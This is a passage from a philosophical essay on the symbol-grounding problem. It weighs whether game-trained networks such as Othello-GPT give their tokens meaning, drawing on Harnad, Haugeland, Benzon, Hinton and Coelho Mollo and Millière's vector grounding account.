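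The Open University's *Formal systems* draws the same conclusion about the knight. The token could look like a horse or a piece of broccoli, because its only meaning is what the rules let a player do with it. In *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem*, the blogger jackmastermind infers that the grounding problem doesn't arise for concepts that a formal system defines. Describing how a rook moves and where it starts fully explains what a rook is, even if a Chinese character replaces the word. But a complete account of how Chinese speakers combine their character for "dog" with other characters wouldn't explain what a dog is.

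One of Harnad's replies is also weaker for games. People who think the mind works by manipulating symbols have suggested connecting a symbol system to the world with cameras and other devices. Harnad objects that this underestimates how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to. This is a strong objection for horses, which can resemble other animals in endless ways, but much less so for chess, which is one of Haugeland's formal systems and therefore digital, meaning that a piece is definitely on a square or definitely not. Connecting the internal board of Karvonen's network to a wooden one would take a camera, a fairly simple vision program and a list matching tokens to squares.

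Searle's comparison of the mind to digestion also works less well for games. He says that a computer simulation of a mind isn't a mind, just as a simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. But a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. Two programs that exchange moves without a board produce real checkmates, because a checkmate is just a certain arrangement of roles. Searle could accept this and still deny that either program understands what it is doing.

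### Why the result may not carry over to language

The writer William Benzon has compared chess and language as test cases for AI in a series of blog posts that includes *AI, Chess, and Language 3.3* (2024). He says the two have very different "geometric footprints". Everything in chess happens on the board, whereas people use language to talk about anything in the world. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 ways to begin, and in principle one could go on to list every possible game. Benzon sees no way, even in principle, to list every text that makes sense.

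One of his examples is Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. The poet John Hollander wrote two lines to go before it, about the slumber of crimson thoughts, and the sentence makes sense in his poem. Speakers can always find new uses for old words in this way. But the rules of chess fix in advance which moves can follow which, so no earlier moves could make it legal for a bishop to move like a knight.

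In a later working paper, *Computation, Chess and Language in Artificial Intelligence*, Benzon argues that intelligence has to work in a geometrically complex world with limited resources, and that having a body is therefore a formal condition of intelligence. This brings him close to Harnad on language. His argument also implies that evidence from Othello-GPT can't settle much about chatbots, since there may be so little to know about a disc that a network can recover all of it from the record of moves.

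### What a record leaves out

Players care about more than which moves are legal. They try to win, and they treat some moves as mistakes.

Random games of Othello contain no information about the goal of the game. If the rules gave the win to the player with fewer discs, the legal moves would be the same, and a program that picks among them at random would produce the same records. The version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games therefore can't have learned which player wins, even though it may represent every disc on the board correctly.

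Records of human games are different, because people's moves reflect what they want. Players protect their queens and attack the opponent's king, and a network that predicts their moves well must learn patterns that exist only because checkmate wins. Karvonen's network also estimates the players' skill, and skill ratings are based on wins and losses. The records therefore contain information about the goal, but as a fact about what players tend to do.

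A norm, unlike a tendency, makes some moves wrong and not just unusual. Moving a bishop like a knight breaks a rule. Leaving a queen where a pawn can take it usually breaks no rule but defeats the player's purpose. Training on game records imposes another standard, which is to match the player's move, even when it was a blunder.

The missing goal would be easy to add, since, as Haugeland points out, winning positions in chess are precisely defined, which makes the goal as formal as the rules. It is harder to answer the objection that nothing is at stake for the system. Mind Matters (2019) quotes David Gelernter's remark that Deep Blue can win at chess, but not because it wants to. Haugeland discusses the similar idea that a system can't mean anything by its tokens unless it cares about what it is saying. He isn't convinced that this rules out computers, because if a robot always acted disappointed,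 ambitious or embarrassed in the right circumstances, it would be hard to say what it lacked. No move predictor comes close to behaving like that. Othello-GPT, for example, produces the next move of a lost game the same way it produces any other move.

In his later work, Haugeland put more emphasis on what players contribute. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains that he thought people recognize rooks and pawns as such because they know the standards that make something a game of chess. Playing also takes practical skills, such as recognizing and handling the pieces and coping with the other player. A network trained on game records deals with an opponent only as a source of further tokens.

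### The vector grounding problem

Harnad's original argument doesn't quite fit neural networks. He agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that networks aren't symbol systems, because their states don't combine and recombine like the parts of a sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restate the problem for systems that compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. How could a list of numbers be about anything, apart from what people take it to mean? They think the discussion has confused five things that people call grounding:

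| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it is about |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the same system's representations of sights, sounds or movements |
| Relational | A word and other words |
| Communicative | What two speakers each take a word to mean |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts |

They argue that only the first solves the problem. The others, including Harnad's own solution, connect representations to further representations. Linking the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse doesn't explain what makes the image about horses. On this view, senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to have meaning. The "unsupervised grounding" that Yuan and Søgaard reported for Othello looks relational by this classification, since it matches one model's activations with another's.

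Drawing on philosophical theories of representation, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that an internal state is about something in the world if, roughly, it meets three conditions:

1. The state carries information about the thing, through some chain of causes.
2. The system uses the state because it carries this information.
3. Carrying the information is the state's function, which it acquired through evolution or learning.

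The third condition makes error possible. A heart that stops pumping has failed at something, because past hearts survived by pumping blood. Similarly, a state whose function is to track edges in a visual scene is in error if it is active when there is no edge.

They see two ways for a language model to meet the conditions. One is training on human preferences. If people reward the more accurate of two answers, training favors internal states that help the model get facts right, and accuracy depends on the world and not only on other text. The other is next-token prediction alone, in domains where tracking the underlying situation is the most efficient way to predict. Their main example is Othello-GPT. Probes and interventions provide the evidence for the first two conditions, and training kept the states that track the board because they helped the network predict legal moves. The third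 condition has some content here because the neuron on row 4 sometimes marks three white discs as black. If later layers fail to correct this, the network misrepresents the state of the game.

On Haugeland's account, a position in a game is nothing more than what the moves and rules determine. One might object that the board in Othello isn't outside the record, so "D4 is theirs" could be a complicated fact about a list of tokens, and that the synthetic games had no physical board, only a program choosing moves at random. But this objection assumes that a position is something more than Haugeland says it is. Because the moves and rules determine the contents of every square, Othello-GPT is a favorable case for grounding but a poor guide to other cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call games a special class, with a fixed set of things to represent and definite standards of success,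 and expect prediction alone to ground other language models only in limited domains.

Their account implies that the network's internal board should match the game, but not that the network should win. By the same reasoning, a network trained with rewards for winning, like AlphaZero, would have states whose function is to help it win, whether or not it cares about winning.

The account also has an odd consequence. Suppose someone set a network's parameters at random and they happened to match a trained model's exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that this network's states would mean nothing, because no training gave them a function. If the trained model were Othello-GPT, the two networks would make the same predictions in every game and respond in the same way to every intervention, so anything the random one lacks would make no difference to how it plays.

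### Where Hinton and Harnad disagree

Hinton and Harnad both think that neural networks learn useful internal representations. In 1990, Harnad gave networks the central task of learning which features distinguish horses from everything else. But they disagree about what a network has to learn from. Harnad's network would receive the images that horses project onto the eye. Hinton's family-tree network received only arbitrary symbols and still found features such as a person's generation. Hinton thinks a word's meaning consists of such features and how they interact, so a system that recovers them from symbols has recovered the meaning. Harnad thinks the features are still like entries in a dictionary, which refer only to other entries.

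The English and Italian family trees have the same shape, so swapping every English name with the matching Italian one would leave the complete list of facts unchanged. The facts therefore determine what role each person has in a family, but not which of two people has it. Othello's symmetries likewise leave open which square is which, but that is only a matter of labeling, whereas Colin and his Italian counterpart are two different men. A system that knows only their places in a diagram knows nothing that would help it find either of them.

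Hinton could reply that large language models learn from far richer text, in which few things have an exact double. McCarthy's point about ciphers supports this, since a longer text can be read in fewer ways. Harnad could accept that only one reading is possible and still say that someone outside the system has to supply it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take a position between the two. They agree with Harnad that relations among words aren't enough to give words meaning, but they think other people can provide the link to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still talk about it, because their use of the word goes back through other speakers to someone who has. They say a language model is one more link in such a chain. Harnad also allows some words to get their grounding from others, as "zebra" does from "horse" and "stripes". But he thinks each system needs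 some words that it has grounded through its own senses, as everyone who talks about uranium has. He and they disagree about whether the chain has to start inside the system. No experiment on Othello-GPT bears on that question, because an Othello disc has no features beyond the game for anyone to sense.

### Does reasoning need meaning?

Formal logic suggests that a lot of reasoning doesn't require knowing what the symbols mean. Haugeland explains that the rules of algebra preserve truth whatever the letters stand for. A student can multiply out a true equation from a physics problem without knowing that one letter is a mass, and the result will still be true. A computer can do the same by following rules that apply only to the shapes of the symbols. The work is useful because the rules fit what the symbols mean, even though neither the student nor the computer uses that meaning.

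Reasoning in the thin sense, deriving a justified move from the position and the rules, depends only on the roles that the rules give the pieces. If moving a rook to e8 gives checkmate, it does so because of how the pieces move, whether they are wooden figures, helicopters or activations in a network. A system has to get these roles right to derive the checkmate. If chess terms mean nothing beyond these roles, such a system has all the meaning it needs for the derivation. If Haugeland is right that the tokens of a formal game mean nothing, the derivation requires no meaning.

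In chess, the record and the rules settle every premise about the position, so a system doesn't need to see a board to check one. This is less reassuring outside games. A valid argument about horses can start from a false premise, and a system that knows about horses only through text can't check the premise by observing them.

The steps of the derivation don't depend on having a goal, though many people would say that a player who reasons about a move has a reason to make it. Suppose the programmers of a tablebase changed one line so that the player who gets checkmated wins. The program would work backwards from the same final positions and produce equally correct tables for the new game, but people would still have to decide which game they wanted to play.
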